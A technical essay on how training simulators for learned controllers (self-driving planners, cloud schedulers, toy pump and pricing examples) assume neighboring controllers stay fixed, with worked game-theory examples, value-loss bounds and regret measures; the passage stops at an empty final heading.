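# The Static-Neighbor Assumption in Training Simulators for Learned Controllers

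## What simulators assume about neighboring controllers

A learned controller is a control policy that engineers fit by reinforcement learning or by imitation of examples, instead of writing its rules by hand. Learned controllers steer experimental cars, divide processor time among a data center's customers and set the rate at which computers send data over the internet. Most of them work alongside other controllers. A car shares the road with other cars, some driven by people and some by another company's software, and a program that allots processor time shares its cluster with programs of the same kind. A neighbor is any other controller that acts on the same road, network, cluster, grid or market.

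Training mostly takes place in a simulator, a program that computes what happens next from the current situation and the controller's latest action. The simulator must also represent the neighboring controllers. The static-neighbor assumption is that a neighbor's behavior, or the rule that produces it, is the same in training as in deployment. Developers often make this assumption implicitly when they choose a simulator.

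A policy maps what the controller observes (the state) to what it does (the action). *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) trains a driving policy whose state includes the lanes, traffic lights, route, obstacles, nearby vehicles and the car's own motion, and whose action is a steering angle and an acceleration. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, the simulator returns a new state and a reward (a number that scores the step), and the training algorithm shifts the policy toward actions that bring a larger total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. *SIMPPO* (Qiu, Mao and colleagues, 2022), a study of resource management in cloud computing, separates this training stage from a serving stage, in which the policy still chooses actions but no longer changes. Because the policy is fixed during serving, it cannot correct a wrong assumption about its neighbors.

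### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, a public benchmark built on 1,282 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. In its open-loop test, the car follows its recorded path whatever the policy proposes, and the score measures how close the proposal comes to what the human driver did. In its closed-loop test, the policy's choice moves the car, so a half-meter error carries over to the next step and the policy has to deal with it.

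The two tests can rank policies in opposite orders. UrbanDriver, a learned planner, scored 0.90 in nuPlan's open-loop test and 0.68 in closed loop among replayed traffic, while a simple rule-based planner scored 0.30 and 0.73. (The tests use different measures, so the reversal in rank is more informative than the size of either change.)

In a closed-loop simulator, the policy's actions affect the car it drives, but they need not affect anyone else. The trained car can move freely through traffic that only replays a recording.

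### Four ways to model a neighbor

The most abstract way is to fold the neighbor into the dynamics of the environment. Let a be the learned controller's action, b the neighbor's action and π the neighbor's policy. The probability of the next state s′ is then

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b).

The sum runs over everything the neighbor might do. As long as π stays fixed, the left side is one fixed law of motion, and the learned controller can treat it like friction or gravity. If π changes, the law changes too, although no variable on the left shows the change. The environment is then non-stationary, meaning that the same state and action lead to different outcomes at different times because something unobserved has changed. According to Qiu and colleagues, the standard assumption in single-agent reinforcement learning is that only the agent affects its environment. The cloud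 controllers they reviewed were designed around a literal version of this assumption, in which an isolated machine runs one customer's application and has no neighbors.

A second form is the scripted disturbance, in which an engineer specifies in advance what the neighbor will do, for example cut in two seconds after the start and then brake. *MIXSIM* (Suo, Wong and colleagues, 2023) describes hand-designed scenarios as a common industrial method for testing self-driving vehicles under precise interactions, though one that takes meticulous work to make realistic. A script with random timing still belongs in this category if the random draws come from a fixed distribution.

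Some simulators move neighbors according to recorded data instead of an engineer's script. *DriverGym* (Kothari, Perone and colleagues, 2021), which presents an open-source training environment, defines log replay as moving the surrounding vehicles exactly as they moved when recorded. Replay is harmless when the recording is an exogenous trace, meaning that the controller could not have affected it. Sunlight on a solar panel, for example, would have been the same whatever a battery controller did with the power. But the drivers in a traffic log were responding to the car that recorded them, so replay stays faithful only while the trained car stays close to the recorded path. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026), a test of traffic simulators, found many collisions and unsafe interactions under log replay once the vehicle departed from the log. Some collisions of this kind are artifacts of replay, because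 a replayed car will drive straight into a vehicle that has slowed down in front of it, which a human driver would try to avoid.

The fourth form is easy to miss because the neighbor does react, but its rule for reacting stays the same throughout training. A simulated car might brake when the trained car cuts in, for example, so its path isn't fixed by a script or a recording. *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026) has an evaluation of this type, in which one learned car drives among vehicles that all follow rule-based policies. A neural network that imitates human traffic belongs in the same category once its designers stop training it. Driving papers tend to contrast "reactive" with "non-reactive" simulation, but a reactive neighbor of this kind removes only part of the static-neighbor assumption, because the policy trains with only one set of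 reactions.

### Replay and reactive traffic in nuPlan

nuPlan offers recorded and rule-based neighbors side by side. In its non-reactive mode the other road users replay the log. Karnchanachari and colleagues note that a closed-loop simulation of this kind quickly diverges from reality if the planner acts differently from the recorded driver. In the reactive mode the other vehicles start from their recorded positions and speeds, and from then on they follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for how a driver follows the car ahead. The formula comes from research on traffic jams: in 2000 Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used it to reproduce patterns of congestion on German freeways. In its usual form it reads

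acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (G/s)²], with G = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)).

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, s the gap to the car ahead and Δv the speed at which that gap is closing. G, the gap the driver wants, depends on the gap kept at a standstill (s₀), the time headway (T), the maximum acceleration (a) and the comfortable braking rate (b). The car speeds up toward v₀ on an empty road and brakes when the actual gap falls below G.

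Suppose a reactive car is traveling at 10 meters per second, with a desired speed of 15, a headway of 1.5 seconds, a standstill gap of 2 meters and a maximum acceleration of 1 meter per second squared. Its desired gap is 17 meters. If the trained car merges 10 meters in front of it at the same speed, the reactive car brakes at about 2.1 meters per second squared under the formula. A replayed car would continue at its recorded speed.

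At every step, nuPlan searches the map for each vehicle's path, finds the nearest object that lies on that path or could cross it, measures the gap, applies the IDM formula and moves the vehicle along the center of its lane. This reduces false collisions and lets scenarios run longer. Even in the reactive mode, only vehicles follow the IDM. Pedestrians and cyclists replay the log because Karnchanachari and colleagues judged their behavior often uncooperative and hard to model. The IDM also doesn't model multiple lanes. As a workaround for merges, the simulator can stretch the footprint of other vehicles in proportion to their speed, which makes a car give way sooner.

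The rule-based planner with the closed-loop score of 0.73 was itself an IDM planner, so it used the same formula as the simulated traffic. It had the highest closed-loop scores of the four baselines, but Karnchanachari and colleagues warn that the similar assumptions behind planner and traffic may have given it an unfair advantage in the reactive mode. Real neighbors may not share the planner's assumptions.

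### Neighbors that adapt, and neighbors that people retune or replace

The assumption can fail in deployment because of three different changes. The everyday examples that follow are illustrations and not reported cases.

A neighbor adapts when it keeps learning. Suppose a commuter notices that one make of driverless car always yields at a certain on-ramp. At first she waits for a gap, and after some weeks she pushes in. She was already reacting to other cars, but now she has adapted, because the rule she follows when reacting has changed.

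Retuning means that someone changes a neighbor's settings, as when a driver shortens the following distance on his cruise control. If the cruise control worked like the IDM car above, cutting its headway from 1.5 to 0.8 seconds would shrink its desired gap from 17 to 10 meters. The same merge would then produce braking of about 0.2 meters per second squared instead of 2.1. A policy that learned to rely on the harder braking would end up with a car very close behind it, even though the formula is the same.

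Replacement puts a different controller in the neighbor's place, as when a family trades in its car for one with another manufacturer's driver assistance. The new controller need not resemble the old one at all, and there may be no setting of the old one that would reproduce it.

These changes can be hard to tell apart from outside. A software update to a fleet of cars may alter one threshold or install a new policy, but other road users see only that the cars drive differently. The same is true on cloud platforms. Qiu and colleagues describe controllers that train together and enter an endless cycle of adapting to one another. They also describe customers who add, remove and update the functions running there, and an update might retune a function or replace it.

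None of the four forms of neighbor model includes any of these changes. Scripts and replayed logs also misrepresent neighbors that have not changed, because real neighbors react. So if a policy trained on replay does badly on the road, this alone does not show that its neighbors adapted, or that anyone retuned or replaced them. They may just have reacted as they always do when another car behaves unexpectedly.

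### How common the practice is

Nobody appears to have counted how many learned controllers train beside static neighbors. The available evidence consists of researchers' statements about their own fields, and most of these researchers were proposing an alternative. In 2023 Suo and colleagues called non-reactive replay of real scenarios the "prevailing way" to test self-driving vehicles in simulation. They meant a practice even stricter than nuPlan's non-reactive mode, because the vehicle under test cannot carry out its own actions either. Several of them worked at Waabi, a self-driving company, and their paper presents a reactive replacement, which is perhaps a reason to discount the phrase a little. But others in the industry could easily have contradicted a statement about common practice.

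In 2021, Kothari and colleagues compared six open-source environments for training driving policies. Three of them (TORCS, Highway-Env and the official version of CARLA) move the other cars by hand-written rules. SMARTS uses rules or models fitted to data, CRTS uses recorded logs, and their own DriverGym offers fitted models or logs. The comparison has no category for neighbors that keep learning.

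Newer work still uses replayed traffic. Canevaro and colleagues trained DriveMLP alongside it in 2026. *TerraZero*, a paper from the same year on training driving policies by self-play, classifies the NAVSIM benchmark as non-reactive. It adds that most traffic models learned from logs ignore the trained car or respond to it only to a limited degree, and that the response degrades over long runs.

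Qiu and colleagues made the broadest statement about the cloud, writing in 2022 that all existing solutions based on reinforcement learning were single-agent and that each controller did not account for any other. Their claim covers the research literature up to 2022 and does not establish what commercial providers run.

### Why designers accept the assumption

Replaying a recorded neighbor takes only one lookup per step, whereas a reactive neighbor's behavior must be computed, and a learned reactive neighbor requires running a neural network. When Karnchanachari and colleagues tried to drive nuPlan's traffic with an existing motion-forecasting network, they had to limit the number of simulated vehicles to keep the running time acceptable. The network also predicted each vehicle's motion separately, and some of the vehicles collided.

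*Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026), a paper on trajectory prediction, also returned to log replay partly to save computation. Making the surrounding vehicles respond during training had required more computation without a consistent gain. This is weaker evidence for replay than it may seem, because the experiment tied each vehicle to its recorded destination to keep it plausible, and the vehicles then followed their recorded paths almost exactly. The experiment therefore compared two kinds of traffic that were both in effect non-reactive, as the paper acknowledges, and the paper lists the absence of responsive neighbors as a limitation.

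Replay also uses movements that human drivers actually made, and a simulated driver can be worse than a recorded one even though it reacts. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) compared the two in training. Training with reactive neighbors gave results more than 23% better over the first second of a run, but training on replay gave better results between four and six seconds. According to the paper, this may be because simulated neighbors drift or turn passive over several seconds while recorded ones stay assertive. An equal mixture of the two produced the most robust policy. On this evidence, replay has some value as training material aside from any savings it offers.

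Replaying recorded traffic also preserves rare events. *DRARL* (2025) concerns training on disengagements, the moments when an automated car hands control back to a person. If the surrounding vehicles can react, they will probably not repeat the maneuver that caused the disengagement. The paper calls direct replay "basic but practical" and notes that it is widely used in accident analysis, but warns that a policy trained on replay can overfit to a single recorded trajectory, which may make the policy more dangerous.

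Simulator designers often cannot obtain the real neighboring controller. A company that trains a driving policy does not ordinarily have the source code of its competitors' cars, and a cloud customer cannot inspect other customers' controllers. Even a designer who has the current code does not have next year's version. The designer therefore needs a substitute, and a recording at least shows what the neighbor once did.

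The assumption also makes the mathematics easier. *Learning to drive from a world on rails* (2021) explicitly assumes that the agent and its environment are independent, and reports that this "significantly simplifies" reinforcement learning. If nothing in the log responds to the car, a single recording can be used to evaluate every action the car might have taken, without predicting how others would have reacted.

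Some rewards depend on the assumption, and DriveMLP is the clearest case. Canevaro and colleagues reward the policy for staying close to the path and speed of the human driver in the log. With their settings the reward at each step is approximately

r = 0.7 · exp(−d / 3k) + 0.3 · exp(−|Δv| / 4),

where d is the distance between the trained car and the recorded car, k the distance that the recorded car covered in that step, and Δv the difference between their speeds in meters per second. A car that is three steps' travel away from the recorded position keeps about 37% of the position term. Canevaro and colleagues say that this reward "would not be well-defined" in a fully reactive simulator. If the trained car deviated, the other cars would respond, and the human driver's path would no longer be a valid reference.

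If traffic reacted to the trained car, a computer could still calculate the car's distance from the recorded driver's path, but that distance would no longer be a reliable measure of how well the car drives. Suppose the recorded driver moved into a gap and the trained car hesitates. In replay, the gap stays open, and moving into it remains the right answer. With reactive traffic, another car may have closed the gap, and the reward would then pull the policy toward an occupied space.

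The difficulty arises with rewards that measure distance from a recorded driver, not with reinforcement learning in general. Kothari and colleagues also trained a policy beside replayed cars with a reward of this type, but their environment accepts hand-written rewards too, such as collision penalties, which apply whether or not the other car reacts. Designers therefore accept replay in exchange for being able to take the standard of good driving from data instead of writing it down.

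Canevaro and colleagues treat replay as valid only near the recording and built that limit into training. An episode ends with a penalty if the car leaves the drivable area, overlaps another vehicle or obstacle, or departs too far from the recorded driver, which in practice means exceeding twice the recorded speed. They included the last rule because the replayed vehicles' behavior may stop making sense around a car that has strayed so far. This rule keeps the policy out of situations where the missing reactions would be most obvious, although the finished policy still scored well in nuPlan's reactive mode.

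## Theory: what a policy learns beside a fixed neighbor

Training a controller beside static neighbors yields what game theory calls a best response, a policy that is optimal given how those neighbors behave. The short calculations below show how that policy behaves after someone retunes or replaces a neighbor.

### From a game to a single-controller problem

The standard model of several controllers in one system is the Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as the stochastic game. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) defines it by a set of controllers, a set of states, a set of actions for each controller, the probability of each next state given the current state and everyone's actions, a reward function for each controller, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps from now counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one,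 so with γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much.

A policy's value in a given state is the expected total discounted reward from following it from that state onward. In a game, this value also depends on the other controllers' policies, so a policy that is best beside one neighbor may be poor beside another.

Now let the neighbor follow one policy π throughout. The next state then follows one fixed law, as shown earlier, and the reward likewise reduces to an average over the neighbor's possible actions b:

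r̄(s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · r(s, a, b).

The result is a Markov decision process (MDP), the usual model of a single controller in a fixed environment. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) calls it the player's induced MDP. While π stays fixed, a policy has exactly the same value in the induced MDP as in the game. When the other agent's policy is both fixed and known, standard planning methods find the optimal policy (Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues, 2019, *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes*).

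The solution of the induced MDP is a best response, the policy that does best against one given neighbor policy. According to *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (2023), a best response to fixed neighbors can always be deterministic, meaning it takes the same action whenever it is in the same state. Rock-paper-scissors, which Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2019) use as an example in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, shows how such a policy can fail against a different opponent. The best response to an opponent who always plays paper is to play scissors every round, but this policy loses every round to an opponent who always plays rock. Random play would break even on average against both opponents, but it scores lower than scissors in training against the first.

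The reduction requires the neighbor's choice to depend only on the state s and on chance. *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (2024) notes that most research on multi-agent reinforcement learning considers only policies of this kind, which ignore the time and past events. A real neighbor's choice can depend on the past. Suppose a truck driver alternates between letting a car merge and refusing one. His rule never changes, but a policy with no record of his last choice will meet two different responses in what looks like the same state. To restore the reduction, the designer would have to add the driver's last choice to s.

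The convergence proofs of single-controller reinforcement learning also require a fixed environment. Q-learning, a common algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows action a in state s. After each step it moves the estimate a little toward r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. This value is a sample that depends on one draw of the neighbor's action. Zhang and colleagues report that the estimates converge to the optimal ones if there are finitely many states and actions and the sizes of the adjustments meet certain conditions. That result assumes that every sample comes from the same MDP. If someone retunes the neighbor halfway through training, the samples come from two MDPs, and the estimates may not be correct for either one.

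If the neighbor changes after training, the proof is still correct, but the policy is a best response to the neighbor as it was during training. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) sorts learning algorithms into five categories by how they handle changes in other agents' behavior. Training beside a static neighbor belongs to the least sophisticated category, called "ignore", in which the algorithm optimizes as if the environment were stationary and in effect treats any change as random fluctuation.

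### Two pumps and one tank

A small example can be worked out completely. Two pumps keep the water in a tank at a set level. Let x be the surplus above that level (negative if the water is too low), and let u1 and u2 be the amounts that the pumps add in one step. Rain and leaks add unpredictable noise:

x′ = x + u1 + u2 + noise.

Each pump acts in proportion to the surplus, so that u1 = −k1·x and u2 = −k2·x. The number k is the pump's gain, the share of the surplus that it removes in one step. The cost of each step is x², and pumping is free. Substituting the two rules gives

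x′ = (1 − k1 − k2) · x + noise.

The expression in brackets is the loop factor. If its absolute value is below 1, a surplus shrinks from step to step and the loop is stable. If it is above 1, the surplus grows. If the factor is negative, surpluses and shortages alternate from step to step. *Characterization and Computation of Feedback Nash Equilibria* (Cavalagli, Bemporad and Zanon, 2026) analyzes the general form of this system, with any number of controllers and a penalty on their effort. The gains add up in the same way in that form.

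Both policies stay frozen here, but pump 2's gain may differ between training and deployment. This difference represents retuning if an operator changed a setting, and replacement if someone installed a different pump or removed the old one (k2 = 0). Neighbors that keep learning are a separate problem. The calculation holds for any system that obeys the equation, but it does not show how many real systems do.

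Suppose first that pump 1 trains on replay, so u2 is a recorded series of numbers, and that these numbers average zero and are independent of the simulated water level. They then act as additional noise, and pump 1 in effect trains on x′ = x + u1 + noise. The expected cost is lowest when u1 cancels the whole surplus, so training leads to k1 = 1.

Next, suppose pump 1 trains beside a live neighbor with k2 = 0.3. That neighbor removes 30% of any surplus, so pump 1 faces x′ = 0.7x + u1 + noise. Its best response is to remove the remaining 70%, so training leads to k1 = 0.7.

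Pump 1 can arrive at 0.7 without any information that pump 2 exists. *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (Chu, Gao and Zhang, 2026) studies learners in this position, such as firms in a new market that see the price and their own output but not their competitors. Each learner fits an equation of the form x′ = A·x + B·u to its own data by least squares, then computes the best policy for the fitted equation. The equation leaves out the other players, so it misdescribes the system, but its coefficients include the effect of their reactions. In the tank, the fit gives A = 0.7 instead of 1. Chu and colleagues show that each learner in effect computes a noisy best response to the policies the others were following when the data were collected.

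Their learners also add random variation to their actions. Without it, u1 would always be the same multiple of x, and no amount of data could separate the pump's effect from the effects of the tank and the other pump.

### Over-correction

The table compares the two trained policies beside four neighbors. The last two columns give the long-run average of x² divided by the noise variance. This ratio equals 1 / (1 − f²) when the loop factor f is between −1 and 1.

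| Neighbor's gain in deployment (k2) | Loop factor, trained on replay (k1 = 1) | Loop factor, trained beside k2 = 0.3 (k1 = 0.7) | Average x², trained on replay | Average x², trained beside k2 = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | −1.0 | −0.7 | no limit | 1.96 |
| 1.2 | −1.2 | −0.9 | no limit | 5.26 |

Each policy reaches the minimum cost beside the neighbor represented in its training. Replay removed the neighbor's reaction to the water level, so the policy trained on replay reaches the minimum cost when the neighbor is absent. At k2 = 0.3, that policy's cost is already 10% above the minimum even though nobody has changed pump 2, so this part of the loss comes only from the missing reaction.

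At k2 = 1.0 the replay-trained policy stops working, because both pumps now have the gain that is ideal for a pump on its own. Each removes the whole surplus, so together they remove it twice and leave a shortage of the same size, which they then overfill in the same way. Without noise, a surplus that starts at 10 liters alternates between 10 and −10 forever. With noise, the variance of x grows by the variance of the noise at every step.

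At k2 = 1.2 the swings grow even without noise. A surplus of 10 becomes −12, then 14.4, then −17.3. By itself, though, pump 2 has a loop factor of −0.2 and corrects a disturbance almost completely within one step. Both pumps would appear stable if tested alone.

This failure is over-correction. Several controllers respond to the same deviation, each at a strength suited to acting with less help, so their combined response is too strong. The policy trained beside a live neighbor stays stable in all four rows because it leaves part of the correction to pump 2. But at k2 = 1.2 its average cost is more than five times the minimum, and at 1.3 its loop factor reaches −1, the stability limit.

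The example also shows that training both controllers beside a partner isn't enough. Zhang and colleagues define a Nash equilibrium as a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others. In the tank, every pair of gains that adds up to 1 is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose two pairs of pumps each learn gains of 0.9 and 0.1. If an operator combines the pump with gain 0.9 from each pair, the loop factor is −0.8. Both policies are still best responses to their original partners, but not to each other. Penalizing effort reduces the number of equilibria but doesn't always leave only one. Cavalagli and colleagues cite a proof that a game of this type with N players and no discounting has at most 2^N − 1 equilibria, so a two-player game can have up to three.

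### Reliance

In the tank, a surplus stays constant if nobody acts. Other systems are unstable by themselves, like a tall load that tips further once it begins to lean. Suppose that the lean grows by half in every step and that two machines hold the load upright:

x′ = 1.5x + u1 + u2 + noise.

The neighbor has a gain of 0.8. Effort now costs something, so controller 1 minimizes x² + w·u1², where w is the weight on effort. After the neighbor has acted, a lean has changed by a factor m = 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7, so the neighbor is already keeping the load up and controller 1 can only improve on that. In the notation used here and without discounting, the best-response condition of Cavalagli and colleagues becomes

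m · (1 − w·k1²) = k1 · (1 + w − w·m²).

With no penalty on effort (w = 0), this gives k1 = m = 0.7, for the same reason as in the tank. As w increases, k1 falls. When w is about 1.85, the best response is k1 = 0.3, which gives a loop factor of 1.5 − 0.3 − 0.8 = 0.4, so the pair is comfortably stable.

If the neighbor is then removed, the loop factor becomes 1.2. A lean of 1 degree grows to about 6 degrees in ten steps, without oscillating, because controller 1 pushes in the right direction but too weakly. A controller trained without a neighbor, with the same penalty on effort, would have learned a gain of about 1.01 and kept the load upright with a loop factor of 0.49. Controller 1 could have learned this gain too, but beside this neighbor the extra effort would only have increased its total penalty.

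This is reliance, in which the policy leaves its neighbor to do work that the system needs to stay stable. The policy in the earlier driving example likewise relied on the car behind to brake hard. Retuning the neighbor, without removing it, could also cause the failure, because with k1 = 0.3 the load becomes unstable as soon as the neighbor's gain falls to 0.2.

Training and evaluation beside the original neighbor would not reveal the problem, because the pair is stable. The theory of such games also tends to define stability for the group. *Reinforcement Learning for Inverse Linear-quadratic Dynamic Non-cooperative Games* (2023) admits any set of gains that is stable when all the players act together, so a gain of 0.3 beside a gain of 0.8 is acceptable. The paper explains that some restriction is essential because one player can sometimes lower its own cost with a gain that makes the system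 unstable while another player keeps to a stabilizing rule.

Because of discounting, a finite training cost does not prove that the loop is stable, even before the neighbor changes. Cavalagli and colleagues show that the total discounted cost stays finite as long as the size of the loop factor is below 1/√γ. With γ = 0.9 the limit is about 1.05, so a deviation can grow by 5% in every step while the training cost stays finite.

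Training every controller alone prevents the policy from learning to rely on a neighbor. The precaution works in this example, but beside the original neighbor, the controller with gain 1.01 has an average cost about 2.3 times that of the best response, mostly because it puts so much effort into work that the neighbor would have done. In the tank, the policy trained as if it were alone was the one that produced endless swings.

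A stronger gain protects against reliance on the neighbor but reduces the margin against over-correction. For the unstable load, the loop is stable when k2 lies between 0.5 − k1 and 2.5 − k1. That range is 0.2 to 2.2 with k1 = 0.3, and −0.51 to 1.49 with k1 = 1.01. Its width is 2 in both cases. In a system this simple, choosing a different fixed gain shifts the range of tolerable neighbors but cannot widen it.

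### A bound on the lost value

The pumps and the load obey particular equations, but a more general result limits the value any frozen policy can lose in any Markov game when its neighbor changes by a given amount. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Suppose also that in every state, the distribution of the neighbor's actions shifts by at most ε in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. If ε is 0.01, the old and new neighbors can be matched so that they act differently in at most one step out of a hundred on average.

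Let D be the largest difference, over all states, between the policy's value beside the old neighbor and its value beside the new one. Three quantities contribute to D:

1. The expected reward in the current step changes by at most ε, because rewards span a range of 1.
2. The distribution of the next state also shifts by at most ε. Values span a range of 1/(1 − γ), so this changes the discounted future value by at most γε/(1 − γ).
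3. From the next state onward the two neighbors still differ, which adds at most γD.

Together these give

D ≤ ε + γε/(1 − γ) + γD = ε/(1 − γ) + γD,

and moving γD to the left side gives

D ≤ ε/(1 − γ)².

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) accounts for how long a single departure can affect rewards, and the other accounts for the number of steps at which one can occur. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.01/0.0001 = 100, which is also the highest possible value. The bound therefore does not rule out the policy losing all of its value when the neighbor acts differently in one step out of a hundred.

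The inequality is a special case of the simulation lemma, a standard result on the error that arises when someone computes a policy's value in an inexact model. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the usual proof overstates the error, because it keeps adding new misplaced probability at every step until the total exceeds all the probability there is. They track instead how much the two distributions over states still have in common, which after t steps is at least (1 − ε)^t in the present notation. Their bound then simplifies to

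D ≤ ε / [(1 − γ) · (1 − γ + γε)].

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this gives about 50 out of 100. The two bounds almost agree when the change is small compared with 1 − γ. At ε = 0.001, they give 10 and about 9.1.

Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches the second bound, so the bound can't be improved without further assumptions. Applied to neighbors, their case has a working state that gives a reward of 1 per step and a ruined state that gives no reward and has no exit. In training, the neighbor never takes the action that causes ruin, and the policy's value is 100. In deployment, the neighbor takes that action with probability 0.01 at each step. The step on which it does so gives no reward, and the policy's value falls to about 49.7.

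D measures how far the policy's value can fall. A designer may also want to know how much retraining could recover, which is the gap in value between the old policy and the best response to the new neighbor. Lobel and Parr show that this loss can be up to twice the bound on D, because the training simulator may have both overestimated the value of the selected policy and underestimated the value of the policy that would now be best.

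### Why many systems lose less

The worst case requires ruin to be permanent. In most systems, the effects of a single unusual action by a neighbor fade. If a driver brakes needlessly, for example, traffic may be back to normal half a minute later. Let C be the largest loss in total discounted reward that one different action can cause if the neighbor returns to its old policy afterward. Replacing the full range of values with C in the derivation gives D ≤ εC/(1 − γ). If C is 5, the loss in the example above is at most 5 out of 100.

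One can estimate C from the mixing time ω that Radanovic and colleagues use. They assume that each step multiplies the distance between any two distributions over a system's states by e^(−1/ω). With ω = 5, about 18% of the difference disappears per step, so the effects of one different action add up to at most about 6.5 units of reward, however long the policy runs afterward. No such bound applies to the ruined state, because a system that enters it never returns. A designer who wants to know how much a changed neighbor could matter should therefore first ask whether the neighbor can cause anything irreversible, such as a collision or a blackout.

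A neighbor may also have little effect on how the state changes. Radanovic and colleagues define an agent's influence as the largest shift in the transition probabilities per unit of change in its policy, a number between 0 and 1. A neighbor with an influence of 0 affects rewards but never the state, so the second contribution to D disappears and the bound falls to ε/(1 − γ), or 1 out of 100 in the running example. With an influence of 0.1, the bound is about 11. Influence would be low between two controllers that use the same road at different hours, but not between two pumps in one tank.

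ε is the largest shift in any state, however, so it can be large even when the average shift is small. Suppose an updated car drives exactly as before except when someone merges in front of it, which happens in 1% of its time on the road. Its behavior in driving logs would be 99% identical before and after the update. But ε could be 1, and a policy that spends its time merging would mostly encounter the changed behavior.

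Total variation can also exaggerate a change, because it ignores how far apart two actions are. If an operator retunes pump 2 from a gain of 0.30 to 0.31, the pump's action changes slightly at every water level except zero, so ε is 1, the largest possible shift, and the bound is useless. Yet for the policy trained beside the original pump, the average of x² rises by only 0.01%.

Well-trained policies generally have that tolerance because they sit at the bottom of their cost curves, where a small error in any direction raises the cost very little. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, prove this for linear systems with quadratic costs, which include the pumps. If a designer fits a model and computes the best controller as though the model were exact, the extra cost grows with the square of the model's error, provided that error is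 small enough. Halving the error therefore cuts the extra cost to about a quarter. A neighbor with linear feedback is part of the system that the learned controller faces, so retuning that neighbor has the same effect as an error in the model.

For the pump trained beside k2 = 0.3, the extra cost is about 1% when the neighbor's gain has changed by 0.1, 10% at 0.3, and 96% at 0.7. At a change of 1.0, the loop is unstable and the average cost grows without bound. Because the extra cost rises slowly near the training condition and steeply further out, a policy that passes tests with slightly altered neighbors may still fail badly with one that differs more.

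Mania and colleagues give a similar warning about their own result. A controller that treats its model as exact is guaranteed to be stable only if the model error is much smaller than the error allowed by an earlier robust controller, which was designed to tolerate error. The bound on the robust controller's extra control cost grows in direct proportion to the error, which is worse when the error is tiny, but the bound holds for larger errors. Training beside a single static neighbor produces a controller that treats its model as exact, because nothing in the simulator represents uncertainty about the neighbor.

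## Theory: what changes when the neighbor adapts

The neighbors of the pumps and the unstable load changed for outside reasons, such as an operator altering a setting or removing a machine. A neighbor that adapts may change because of the learned controller. In that case, to predict how well a new policy will perform, a designer has to predict how the neighbor will respond to it, and a recording made under an old policy does not contain that response.

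### Why a recording gives the wrong score

Suppose there are two shops, one of them run by a learned controller, and each morning each shop either holds its price or undercuts the other. If both hold, each earns 2. If both undercut, each earns 1. If only one undercuts, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. The neighboring shop holds on the first day and then copies whatever the controller did the day before.

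If the controller held throughout the log, the neighbor did too. Over 100 rounds, a simulator that replays this log gives the controller 300 for undercutting (3 per round) and 200 for holding. In live play, the neighbor copies the undercutting from the second round on, so the controller earns 3 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 102, while holding still earns 200.

More data would not correct the mistake. If the neighbor held in h of the 100 recorded rounds, replay gives a score of 2h for always holding and 100 + 2h for always undercutting, so undercutting scores 100 higher whatever the value of h.

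Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, describe the same problem in the standard measure of success in online learning. Regret is the difference between what the best alternative would have earned and what the learner did earn. The usual version, external regret, assumes that the neighbor would have made the same moves whatever the learner did. Policy regret lets the neighbor react to the alternative. Let a₁, a₂, … be the learner's actions, r the reward, and b_t(…) the neighbor's move in round t, which depends on the learner's earlier actions. For alternatives that repeat one action y, the two measures are

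external regret = max_y Σ_t r(y, b_t(a₁, …, a_{t−1})) − Σ_t r(a_t, b_t(a₁, …, a_{t−1}))

policy regret = max_y Σ_t r(y, b_t(y, …, y)) − Σ_t r(a_t, b_t(a₁, …, a_{t−1})).

Log replay computes the first sum in external regret, because it sets a new action against old reactions. Arora and colleagues call this a peculiar situation, in which the adversary reacts to the original moves while the player "somehow manages to secretly play" others. The two measures rank the shop's policies in opposite orders:

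| Policy | Live total over 100 rounds | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hold | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Always undercut | 102 | 0 | 98 |

Always undercutting has no external regret because it provokes the neighbor into undercutting too, and holding would have earned almost nothing against a neighbor that undercuts. Arora and colleagues warn that an algorithm can reach low regret this way, by making the alternatives it is compared with look bad instead of choosing good actions.

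The distinction also applies when the learner's actions change its situation, as they do in a driving simulator. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) defines both measures for games with changing and partly hidden states.

In this literature, a neighbor is adaptive if its moves depend in any way on the learner's earlier moves. The copying shop counts as adaptive under this definition, although its rule never changes and it is only reactive in the sense used so far. A simulator with the copying rule built in would score both policies correctly, but its designer would have to know the rule. A controller trained in that simulator by reinforcement learning would learn to hold if the state included its own last move and the discount factor was above 0.5.

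### Learning from live play

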